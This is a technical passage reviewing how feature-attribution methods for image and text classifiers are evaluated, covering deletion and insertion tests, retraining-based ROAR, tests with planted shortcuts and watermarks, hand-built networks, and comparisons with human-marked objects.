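The deletion ranking changed considerably between schemes, so a researcher who wanted to show that a particular method was best could often find a scheme that favoured it. The results were just as unstable on a vision transformer, where Picard and colleagues tested nine schemes on 6,000 attributions.

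Insertion rankings on the ResNet50 barely changed. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each partly replaced image was for the network, using the distance between its internal representation and that of the nearest training example. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images still close to it. The stability of the insertion rankings therefore does not necessarily make insertion the better test.

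The shapes of the curves help explain the difference. Deletion starts from an intact photograph, and if the output falls quickly, most of the area under the curve lies in the first few steps. In insertion, which starts from an image that is all filler, a quick rise in the output means the area builds up while most of the image is still filler.

Picard and colleagues think insertion is stable because it favours methods that make the image recognisable again in the fewest steps, whatever the filler. Such methods may restore a recognisable outline without identifying what the network relied on in the full photograph. But even insertion rankings shifted somewhat on the transformer.

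### Removing information without making strange images

A good replacement should remove the information in a pixel and leave an image the network can process normally. Picard and colleagues measured how much information was removed by how far the logits shrink, and how normal the image was by its distance from the training data. Among the existing schemes, those that removed more information also produced images farther from the training data.

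*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports an experiment that hid increasing numbers of segments of a photograph, filling them all with one of six fixed colours or each with its own average colour. The averages hid less from the classifier than any of the fixed colours, and the problem got worse as the segments got smaller. A small segment is often nearly uniform already, so filling segments with their averages leaves a coarse but recognisable picture. Giving each segment a random colour avoided this problem.

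An image may still contain information for the network after all of the original has been replaced. Picard and colleagues tested a ResNet50 on images made entirely of filler, and it still predicted some class confidently for most filler schemes. This matters for tests that use class probabilities, because these must add up to 1. If the filler raises the "jigsaw puzzle" logit, for example, the probability of "goldfinch" can fall even if all the evidence for a goldfinch is still there.

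A generative model can fill the gaps with realistic content, but that content may be the same feature the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An accurate attribution ranks the snow first, the test removes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The prediction hardly changes, so the accurate attribution gets a bad score. Picard and colleagues also show two very different sets of removed pixels, one random and one structured, for which the generative model reconstructed nearly the same picture, so both would get the same deletion score.

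They propose a replacement made for each network. An optimisation procedure searches for an image that produces activations as close to zero as possible in the network's second-to-last layer:

minimise ‖h(image)‖²

Here h is the network up to that layer. If the activations were exactly zero, the final layer would output only its bias terms. The procedure keeps the strength of each wave pattern at the data set's average and adjusts only the phases, which gives the result some of the texture of a natural photograph. The resulting images differ visibly between networks, which supports the view that no single image is empty for all of them.

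This replacement removed more information for a given distance from the training data than the other schemes did. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. The procedure makes the whole image uninformative, but deletion pastes pieces of it into a photograph, and those pieces could activate the network when they sit next to a bird's wing. The results also don't show that the new rankings are more accurate, since nobody knows the correct attributions for these networks. An attribution method could adopt the same image as its reference, which would bring back the advantage of matching the test's replacement.

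### Retraining after removal

A remedy that needs more computation is to train the network on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The new network can learn that the filler carries no information, so a fall in accuracy is better evidence that useful pixels were removed.

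Retraining a classifier on images with pixels removed greatly reduces its loss of accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original images fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unfamiliar, not from lost information.

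They also built a small data set with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

Three standard methods, the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a black reference, and guided backpropagation, did worse than a random ranking on ImageNet and on food and bird photographs. SmoothGrad did no better, but two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring the scores of a single attribution brought only a small improvement. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks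 on each of the study's 540 altered data sets.

Correlated features are the strongest reason to doubt this verdict. If the newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting" and ignores "Host", although both appear in the same headers, a faithful attribution ranks "Posting" first and gives "Host" no importance. ROAR removes "Posting" and trains a new classifier, which learns to use "Host" and is just as accurate as the original. The attribution then gets a poor score even though it was right about the original classifier.

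Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the test has removed a complete set of redundant features. They therefore test several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop. This works if the attribution ranks all the redundant features near the top, but a faithful attribution ranks the copies that the model ignores near the bottom, so accuracy may not drop until almost all the features have been removed. ROAR therefore measures how well a ranking finds information in the data, which isn't always the information that the original model used.

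The shape of the removed area also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels that use no information about any network, scattered random pixels and a single random rectangle. These are the accuracies after retraining on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs:

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
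| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle is a much better "attribution" by ROAR's standard, because a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not a whole missing bird. This casts doubt on the earlier ranking, since some of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may come from the shape of what they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the picture.

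Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps before running ROAR. They made 81 comparisons across three data sets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the score in 76 of them, and replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. For ROAD, a variant of ROAR intended to reduce such distortions, the numbers were 78 and 76. Grad-CAM maps, which are already smooth, showed no clear pattern.

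Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Song and colleagues express this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which implies that processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about its source. They also construct a case in which processing destroys all the information about the model and still improves the score. In this case, the label equals the first of two features, and the original map shows which of the two a model uses. The processed map ranks the first feature higher for every model, so removing the top-ranked feature always removes the information about the label.

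This argument is limited because a noisy map can contain a lot of information and still rank the pixels poorly. Blurring may improve the ranking by averaging out the noise, so better scores after blurring could partly reflect a real improvement. The rectangle's scores can't be explained this way because its position was random.

### Combining deletion and insertion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, propose a cheaper remedy that needs no retraining. They first score each replacement scheme by how far it takes images outside the range the model can handle. Schemes with similar reliability scores tend to rank attribution methods similarly. They also found that reliability affects the two orders of removal in opposite ways: where removing the most important pixels first is informative, removing the least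 important first is less so, and vice versa. They therefore combine the two:

symmetric relevance gain = insertion score − deletion score

If the ranking is random, the combined score is about zero for every replacement value. The features that remain at any stage are then a random selection in both tests, so the two areas are equal on average and their difference is about zero. Deletion and insertion lack this fixed reference point on their own. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 replacement strategies.

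Picard and colleagues couldn't reproduce this consistency. With 12 attribution methods, 10 replacement schemes and 14,000 attributions for a ResNet50, the combined ranking was as unstable as the separate ones. They think the results differ because Blücher and colleagues left out schemes that remove a lot of information. The earlier study also compared only six attribution methods, so its ranking had fewer positions that could change.

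The linear example shows that combining the deletion and insertion scores can't solve the problem in general. For 2a + 5b at (4, 1), with zeros as the replacement, the combined score (insertion minus deletion) is 21 − 5 = 16 for gradient × input and 18 − 8 = 10 for the plain gradient. When the test lowers each feature by 1 instead, the scores are 21 − 17 = 4 and 24 − 14 = 10. Deletion and insertion favour the same method in each case, so subtracting one from the other doesn't change the winner. The combined score can reduce distortion from strange images, but no way of combining the results will make these two tests agree, because their replacements measure different things.

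### Which text metrics can tell a real attribution from a random one?

Tests on text can also contradict each other when the replacement stays the same. Chan and colleagues compare four attributions for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's attribution ranks first on the number of words that must be deleted to change the predicted class (fewer is better) and last on sufficiency.

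Chan and colleagues compared the metrics themselves by pairing attributions from real methods with random scores for the same text. The methods were LIME, word omission (occlusion by deleting a word), the plain gradient and integrated gradients. A metric gets a pair right if it rates the real attribution higher. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of model (BERT or a small convolutional network) and data set (SST, IMDB or news articles). The table gives the average share of pairs that each metric got right.

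| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (restoring words from least to most important) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between a word's score and the probability after its removal | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
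| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric does so badly because removing one word seldom changes the predicted class. When the class stays the same, the real and random attributions tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Metrics based on a change of class also depend on which class the model predicts for an empty text. If the model predicts the same class for the empty text as for the original, removing words may never change the prediction.

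Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are accurate by this standard and need few runs of the model. But comprehensiveness fails to score the real attribution higher for about one text in four. Averaging over thousands of texts reduces these random errors but can't remove a consistent bias towards one method. Comprehensiveness may be biased in this way towards word omission, since both work by deleting words.

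The comparison also assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones. This seems reasonable for text, but ROAR's results called it into question for images. Telling real attributions from random ones is also much easier than ranking two good methods, so a metric could do the first reliably and still put integrated gradients and DeepLIFT in the wrong order.

### Rankings that change with the metric and the network

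Guo and colleagues computed deletion and insertion scores for eight established methods on a transformer that classifies IMDb reviews. Their results show how far these two standard metrics can disagree. The last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.210 | 0.760 | 0.550 |
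| Occlusion | 0.210 | 0.760 | 0.550 |
| Feature ablation | 0.220 | 0.760 | 0.540 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.766 | 0.459 |
| Plain gradient | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.407 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.599 | 0.800 | 0.201 |
| LIME | 0.638 | 0.817 | 0.179 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.655 | 0.819 | 0.164 |

Apart from ties, insertion reverses the deletion ranking, but the two rankings don't deserve equal weight. Deletion scores differ by up to 0.445 and insertion scores by only 0.059, so the difference between the two scores depends almost entirely on deletion. With 10 samples per review, LIME and KernelSHAP are unlikely to have found the most faithful rankings. The small gaps between insertion scores may reflect something other than faithfulness, such as how the model responds to a mostly empty review.

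Guo and colleagues summarise ten metrics by averaging each method's ranks, which hides these differences in scale. A lead of 0.002 on insertion counts as much as a lead of 0.2 on deletion. Region perturbation and iterative removal of features, two of the ten metrics, also remove the highest-scoring features first, as deletion does. All three rank these eight methods in almost exactly the same order, so the average in effect counts that order three times.

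The network matters as well. These are average ranks among 15 methods on scans of the retina, for the vision transformer DeiT and two convolutional networks:

| Method | DeiT | EfficientNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 4.2 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Gradient × input | 5.7 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.8 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| LRP | 12.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

KernelSHAP and gradient × input are among the best methods on the transformer, DeiT, and among the worst on the other two networks, while LRP shows the opposite pattern. The LRP implementation may have lacked the rules for attention layers, which could explain its poor rank on DeiT. A developer who used the ResNet column to choose a method for a transformer would choose badly, even with the same scans and metrics.

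Another reason to doubt KernelSHAP's result on DeiT is that it had the best deletion score of all 15 methods, 0.314, with only 10 samples per image, which is far too few to score 196 patches separately. Either the program scored much larger regions, or an attribution that contained little information about the network got the best score. The published settings for the ten metrics don't include the replacement value, so readers can't check whether it favoured KernelSHAP.

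Guo and colleagues' own method, DeepFaith, ranks first or joint first on all 12 combinations of model and data set. It had an unusual advantage because they trained it on attributions that had passed a filter based on the same ten metrics, then trained it further to make its scores correlate with the effects of removing features. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on deletion and insertion. Sorting features into a ranking normally blocks gradient-based training, so the method uses a smooth approximation of the sort.

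Training an attribution method on removal scores can make its attributions more faithful, to the extent that the scores measure faithfulness, but it also fits the method to the replacement value used in training. To separate the two effects, researchers could train with one replacement value and test with several others, including some that remove much more information.

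## Tests with planted features

In a removal test, the choice of replacement value can change which attribution method scores best. Some researchers avoid this problem by training the model on data with a planted feature that reveals the label. They check that the trained model relies on this feature, then count how often each attribution method ranks it first. The test removes nothing from the inputs, and the researchers know which feature should rank first before they run the attribution methods.

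### Models that use only ten words

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early version of this test by limiting the model instead of adding a cue. They trained logistic regression models and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that each model used at most ten words for any review, and they could read off which words it used. Each attribution method then listed up to ten words per review, and its recall was the share of the model's words that it listed. LIME's recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews.

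A greedy procedure, which keeps removing the word that contributes most to the prediction, did much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often does not change the prediction. Another comparison method, parzen, takes gradients of a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and had low recall.

The test suits LIME, though. The only input to these models is which words occur, so a review with some words dropped is a normal input. Logistic regression is also linear until its last step, like the model that LIME fits. LIME had 15,000 samples per review, and recall ignores the order of the ten words.

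### Planting shortcuts in text

Nobody can simply read off the words that a large neural network uses, so Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted them. They used three data sets: SST2, whose sentences average 20 tokens, IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. In each they planted three kinds of shortcut, built from special tokens that didn't occur in the original texts:

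- *Single token*: the token "#0" or "#1" gives the label.
- *Token in context*: "#0" or "#1" gives the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: "#0" and "#1" both occur, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To make each planted example, they picked a random real text and a random version of the shortcut, inserted the shortcut's tokens at random places and set the label to match. These examples made each data set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not indicate the label.

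They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, on each of the nine combinations of data set and shortcut. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, these networks were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data were only 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The planted label has nothing to do with the rest of the text, so a network can reach 99.7% only by following the shortcut, even when the rest of the review suggests the other label. The networks had also learned the real task, since their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

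Bastings and colleagues mainly measured precision. For a shortcut of k tokens, precision is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. The table averages their results over the nine combinations. The gradient for one token has a number for each dimension of the token's embedding, and there are several ways to combine these numbers into a single score. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the mean is their average.

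| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, padding reference | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, unknown-word token as filler, 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 |

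The L2 norm of the gradient is the simplest method in the table and has no reference input. For BERT, it scored 0.99 or more on seven of the nine combinations. Its lowest score was 0.87, for the token in context on IMDB.

### Which settings matter

The L2 norm finds the shortcut in BERT almost every time, while the mean finds it less than half the time, even though both use the same gradients. Positive and negative values cancel in a mean. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, did as well as the L2 norm. Bastings and colleagues think the use of the mean explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12–13% of the time.

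For integrated gradients on BERT, the reference input matters most. These are the results for the single-token shortcut:

| Reference | SST2 | IMDB | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Padding | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Mask | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

On IMDB, integrated gradients misses the planted shortcut in nearly three out of four reviews with a padding baseline, but finds it almost every time with a mask baseline. The mask baseline does better than padding in eight of the nine combinations. Enguehard also found that the mask does better in tests that remove words. Bastings and colleagues don't remove any words, so the mask's advantage in their test can't come from the baseline matching the value that replaces removed words.

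On BERT, the zero reference had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine combinations, with either 100 or 1,000 steps in the path. This may be because BERT applies layer normalisation to the embeddings before its first layer, a possibility Bastings and colleagues don't discuss. If the path runs through the embeddings before that step, its points differ only in scale, which normalisation removes. The output would then change only very close to zero, between the evenly spaced steps. The completeness check would probably reveal this.

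The signs of the scores may also have been wrong. With the zero reference on IMDB, the shortcut token ranked first in 59% of reviews, but its average rank over all reviews was 105. Its average rank in the other 41% must have been about 255, which is near the bottom of a typical review. Integrated gradients probably gave the token a large negative score in many of these reviews. Using a norm avoids this error because a norm is never negative. But a norm also can't show which class a word favours, so some researchers consider it unsuitable.

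Explaining the logit or the probability made a clear difference only for integrated gradients. If p is the probability and f the logit, then

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

At a single point, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token, so it doesn't change their order. Integrated gradients averages over many points with different values of p, and the factor gives the most weight to the points where p is closest to 0.5. With the mask reference and 100 steps on BERT, switching from the logit to the probability lowered average precision from 0.65 to 0.43.

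Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 had little effect, except for the token in context when integrated gradients explained BERT's probability from a mask reference. LIME was more sensitive to the number of samples. On toxic comments with a single-token shortcut, its precision for BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000, and 3,000 added little. Guo and colleagues used 10 samples when they ranked LIME last on their film reviews.

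The choice of filler also affected LIME's results. For BERT, the unknown-word token did better than the mask in seven of the nine combinations, tied in one and was 0.01 behind in the other. The largest gap was 0.88 to 0.62. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the mask doesn't appear while BERT is trained on the classification task, whereas the unknown-word token does, partly because the training randomly replaces some words with it. The mask can therefore be a good reference for integrated gradients but a weaker filler for LIME in the same network.

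### A different network, a different winner

On the LSTM, the L2 norm falls from first place to second-last. Integrated gradients with a zero reference comes first, although it is one of the worst choices for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let information skip layers, make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

A method's precision also depends on the kind of shortcut. Gradient × input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, with a precision of 1.00 on all three data sets, but its precision was only 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB. A test with only single-token shortcuts would have missed this weakness.

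An attribution method can have low precision on two-token shortcuts without being at fault. Integrated gradients can assign all the credit to one of two necessary features, as it does for min(x₁, x₂), and the test scores that as half wrong. Planting a shortcut shows which tokens the network needs, but not how a method should divide the credit between them. Each result also comes from a single trained network, so small differences may be due to chance.

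### Finding the cue or finding what stands out

A precision of 0.99 means that the gradient's norm ranks the special tokens first in a network that uses them. It might also rank them first in a network that ignores them, because they are unusual. Bastings and colleagues trained networks without the shortcut, but used those networks only to check accuracy.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control on images in *Feature salience*. They made three versions of a collection of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the "confounded" version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a light, translucent watermark. In the "balanced" version, half of each class carried it, so it gave no information about the label. The third version had no watermarks. The team trained 25 convolutional networks on each version.

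The confounded networks relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, which measures how well a classifier separates two classes (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern and 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every test image, with and without the watermark. They ignored the signs of the scores and divided the average score in the watermark by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the two averages were equal. The table gives the average ratios for watermarked images of cats.

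| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Deconvolution sends the output back through the network and keeps only positive values at each ReLU. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, gave 1.79.

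The watermark stands out in every column, most of all for networks trained without it. Its presence in the test image explains 45–67% of the variation in these values, depending on the method, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced explains only 2–3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend far more on how visually striking a structure is than on how useful it is for the task.

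The 2–3% figure somewhat understates the effect of training because it includes test images without the watermark, where there is little to detect. Judging from the published averages and standard errors, training would explain about 11% of the variation in integrated gradients among watermarked cats alone. That is still too little to help a developer who has one network and sees a bright watermark in its attribution map.

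The results also don't prove that the attributions are unfaithful. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. A watermark can influence a network without being a shortcut; for example, a balanced network may need to detect the watermark to discount it. The networks that never saw a watermark in training scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.85 on the confounded test images, so the watermark evidently disturbed their predictions. Clark and colleagues had both versions of every test image, so they could have measured each network's response to the watermark directly by comparing its outputs on the two.

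### The black reference again

The reference input explains part of the watermark's high scores. Clark and colleagues used the software's default settings, so integrated gradients and GradientSHAP compared each photograph with an input of zeros, which represented a black image. A light watermark is far from black, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ raises its scores whatever the network has learned.

They also repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that zero meant white. The pictures were the same, and the retrained networks performed about equally well. For all three kinds of network, GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area a lower score than the same area without the watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks, but showed no visible shift for the third kind.

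Clark and colleagues interpret the reversal as sensitivity to raw pixel values. We would also expect it from changing the reference from black to white, as in the toy whale detector. LRP-ε fits this explanation too, since its built-in reference is zero. But deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark on the reversed scale, so the reference can't be the whole explanation. Those two methods seem to respond to the watermark's edges.

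A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. For the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. The networks learned to use this difference in lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced test images. But every method except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more credit in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training. A brighter image is further from a zero-lightness reference, so this pattern would appear even in a linear model.

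Attributions can reflect a difference in what networks have learned if it is large enough. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained small convolutional networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape was equally common on every background, integrated gradients placed 95% of the credit on or next to the shape. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, that share dropped to 53%, although it varied widely between networks.

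*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the shortcut instead of comparing two extremes. It plants a coloured block, with one colour per class, in 0% to 100% of the training images and trains a separate classifier at each level. Classifiers that depend more on the block are less accurate on clean images, and a good method should attribute less of their predictions to the real content of the images. This tests whether attributions change with the model, which a single classifier trained on planted images can't show.

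### When the right answer depends on a reference

Building a network by hand is another way to know how it works. In *XAI-Units*, Lee and colleagues run most of their tests on small hand-built networks, each with one type of behaviour, such as adding up weighted features or letting one feature cancel another. They usually define a feature's correct score as the change in the output when they set that feature to a reference value, nearly always zero. For a weighted sum, the correct scores are therefore the same as those from occlusion with zeros, and every method in the test came close to them.

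The definition becomes more debatable when features interact. Suppose a network multiplies x by 5 when a switch c is 1, and by 2 when c is 0. At x = 1 and c = 1, the output is 5. Lee and colleagues set x to zero first, which reduces the output to 0, so the correct scores are 5 for x and 0 for the switch. If they had turned off the switch first, the output would have dropped from 5 to 2, and the correct scores would have been 2 for x and 3 for the switch. Shapley values average the scores from the two orders, giving 3.5 for x and 1.5 for the switch.

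In this test, integrated gradients has an error of 0.000 and a sampled version of Shapley values has an error of 0.073. The Shapley error comes from a different convention about feature order, not from a mistake about what the network computes. In the test where one feature cancels another, Lee and colleagues use the opposite convention and remove the cancelling feature first.

Results on the cancellation test also depended on how the network was built. In the hand-built network, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 and Shapley sampling 0.055. Lee and colleagues suggest that the cancelling feature pushes the gradients in the hidden layer to zero, so neither feature gets credit. In networks trained to behave the same way, the two methods had similar errors, 0.060 and 0.068 respectively.

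Another test concerns zeros that carry meaning, such as a heart rate of zero. Lee and colleagues want a method to give such a feature a non-zero score. But their published definition of the correct scores uses a reference of zero here too, so a feature whose value is zero gets a correct score of zero, which is the same problem as in the blood-sugar example. They provide no correct scores for general logical formulas because they found it too hard to define a reference.

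Hand-built networks are good for finding faults in attribution software. One has features that raise every class's logit equally and so can't affect the prediction. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used library Captum, had an average error of 62.9 on this network because it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Applying the step to the logits, as DeepLIFT's inventors recommend, reduced the error to zero. A poor result for DeepLIFT in a published comparison may therefore be due to the implementation rather than the method.

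For text, Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to answer with one fixed token whenever the prompt contains a rare word. They then measured roughly what share of the positive credit each method gave to that word. In a strongly trained version of the model, replacing one token at a time with a blank scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and integrated gradients 0.04. They suspect integrated gradients scored low because its straight path from the blank to the input passes through points that don't correspond to any word. The blank reference could also be a cause, since they tried no other. They didn't test the gradient's norm.

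A more lightly trained version also followed the rare word every time, but the best method gave the word a score of only 0.08. Other words may still affect the exact output that a method explains even when a model always follows a cue, and the usual accuracy check doesn't rule this out.

### A small change or a complete removal

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derive the correct attributions from the trained model itself. Their images are silhouettes of artificial birds with parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. As in occlusion, they measure a part's importance by how much the network's output falls when they erase it.

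The training images include birds with parts missing, so the network has learned to handle such pictures. This avoids the main objection to removal tests, but it is possible only because the researchers control the training data.

In their test on tables of numbers, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use three features, each of which can take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The correct score for a feature is the change in the output when that feature drops by one step. They measure how much each attribution overlaps with these scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

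| Method | Overlap with the correct scores |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

This definition uses the input one step lower as a very close reference, although they say it avoids the need for an outside one. For a small step h, the output changes by approximately h × ∂f/∂xᵢ, so the correct answer is effectively the gradient. The other four methods compared the input with zero, which measures something different. As with the function 2a + 5b, a test that set features to zero could easily have ranked another method first.

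Even though the right answer is known for the bird silhouettes, the ranking of methods depends on which kind of error is measured. LIME has the lowest overlap, 0.293, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT share the highest, 0.380. But LIME is far ahead on a measure of whether important pixels outscore randomly chosen ones, scoring 0.932 against 0.510 for integrated gradients, where 0.5 is chance. LIME scored whole patches that followed the bird's outline, which helped it separate the bird from the background but not one part of the bird from another.

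### From planted cues to natural ones

Planted cues are much simpler than most natural ones. Bastings and colleagues mention a natural shortcut in IMDB reviews, where BERT learns to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignores the rest of the text. The "3" means little without the words around it, and the word order matters. Their planted two-token shortcuts imitate this, but real ratings take many forms, and other evidence in the review usually supports them.

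A planted token also always predicts the label, and no other word carries the same information. In the newsgroup data, by contrast, "Posting" was absent from most posts and appeared with other header words that gave the same information. A network can spread its reliance over all of these words, so no single one gets a high score. Ribeiro and colleagues tested weaker cues by adding ten artificial features, each of which appeared in 20% of the examples of one class and 10% of the other. They trained pairs of random forests that were equally accurate on data with these cues but differed in accuracy by at least five percentage points on data without them. A simulated user picked the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with those from the greedy procedure. However, this user recognised every artificial feature on sight, which a developer looking for an unknown fault can't do.

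Clark and colleagues warn that planted cues that stand out from their surroundings, such as lesions added to medical scans, may also inflate the scores of methods that simply favour striking features. They recommend planting cues that blend in.

A test built from natural material may not establish which features the classifier uses. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, mixed sentences written by people with sentences written by ChatGPT. When a detector classified the mixture as machine-written, they counted an attribution as correct if its top-ranked word came from a ChatGPT sentence. SHAP did best on their automated tests. But they assumed, without checking, that the detector relied on the ChatGPT sentences, so the test could mark a faithful attribution wrong if the detector had reacted to something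 odd in a human sentence.

Some shortcuts, such as the length of a review or the sepia tone of a photograph, are not located in any one part of the input, so a method cannot highlight them. Others are visible but easy to misread. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report that conventional attributions failed to expose some shortcuts based on small patches. Their method links a prediction to regions of particular training images, which can show where the network learned the shortcut.

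A developer can address some of these limits by repeating Bastings and colleagues' test on the network and data in question, using a planted cue that resembles the suspected one. For the newsgroup classifier, the cue could be several invented header words that usually occur together and sometimes indicate the wrong label. The developer could then train a second network on data where those words don't predict the label, and check whether the chosen method highlights them anyway.

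## Human judgement, randomised models and disagreement between methods

Planting a cue requires control over the training data, which a developer with a finished classifier may not have. It is easier to compare an attribution with what people think should matter. Someone outlines the bird in a photograph, or marks the words that make a review positive, and a method does well if its highest scores fall there. This test measures plausibility, and is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the same things people do.

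### Finding the object

The pointing game, the usual check for images, tests whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's outline. Kavak and Wachinger also measure the share of top-ranked pixels inside it. *Playing the Network Backward* uses pixel-accurate outlines because background pixels inside a rectangular box would also count as correct.

These tests need no replacement value, but their scoring rules can inflate a method's score. On the vision transformer in *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP had the best pointing-game score, 0.961. It gives every pixel in a super-pixel the same score, so a whole patch ties for first place, and the test counted a hit if any pixel in that patch lay inside the outline. When the test instead drew one pixel at random from the patch, KernelSHAP fell behind one version of the paper's own method. KernelSHAP also scored a middling 0.565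 for the share of the whole attribution that lay inside the outline, compared with 0.644 for the best established methods.

A method can also find the object without explaining the prediction. Kavak and Wachinger show this by making two attribution maps for each photograph, one for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen wrong class. They measure how similar the two maps are, where 1 means identical. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the total score of a random group of pixels and the effect of replacing them.

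| Method | Pointing game | Similarity between classes | Correlation with effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (ResNet-50 only) | 0.785 | 0.9999 | −0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation (ResNet-50 only) | 0.837 | 0.980 | 0.000 |
| Guided Grad-CAM (ResNet-50 only) | 0.909 | 0.860 | −0.002 |
| Plain gradient, with signs | 0.678 | 0.484 | −0.008 |
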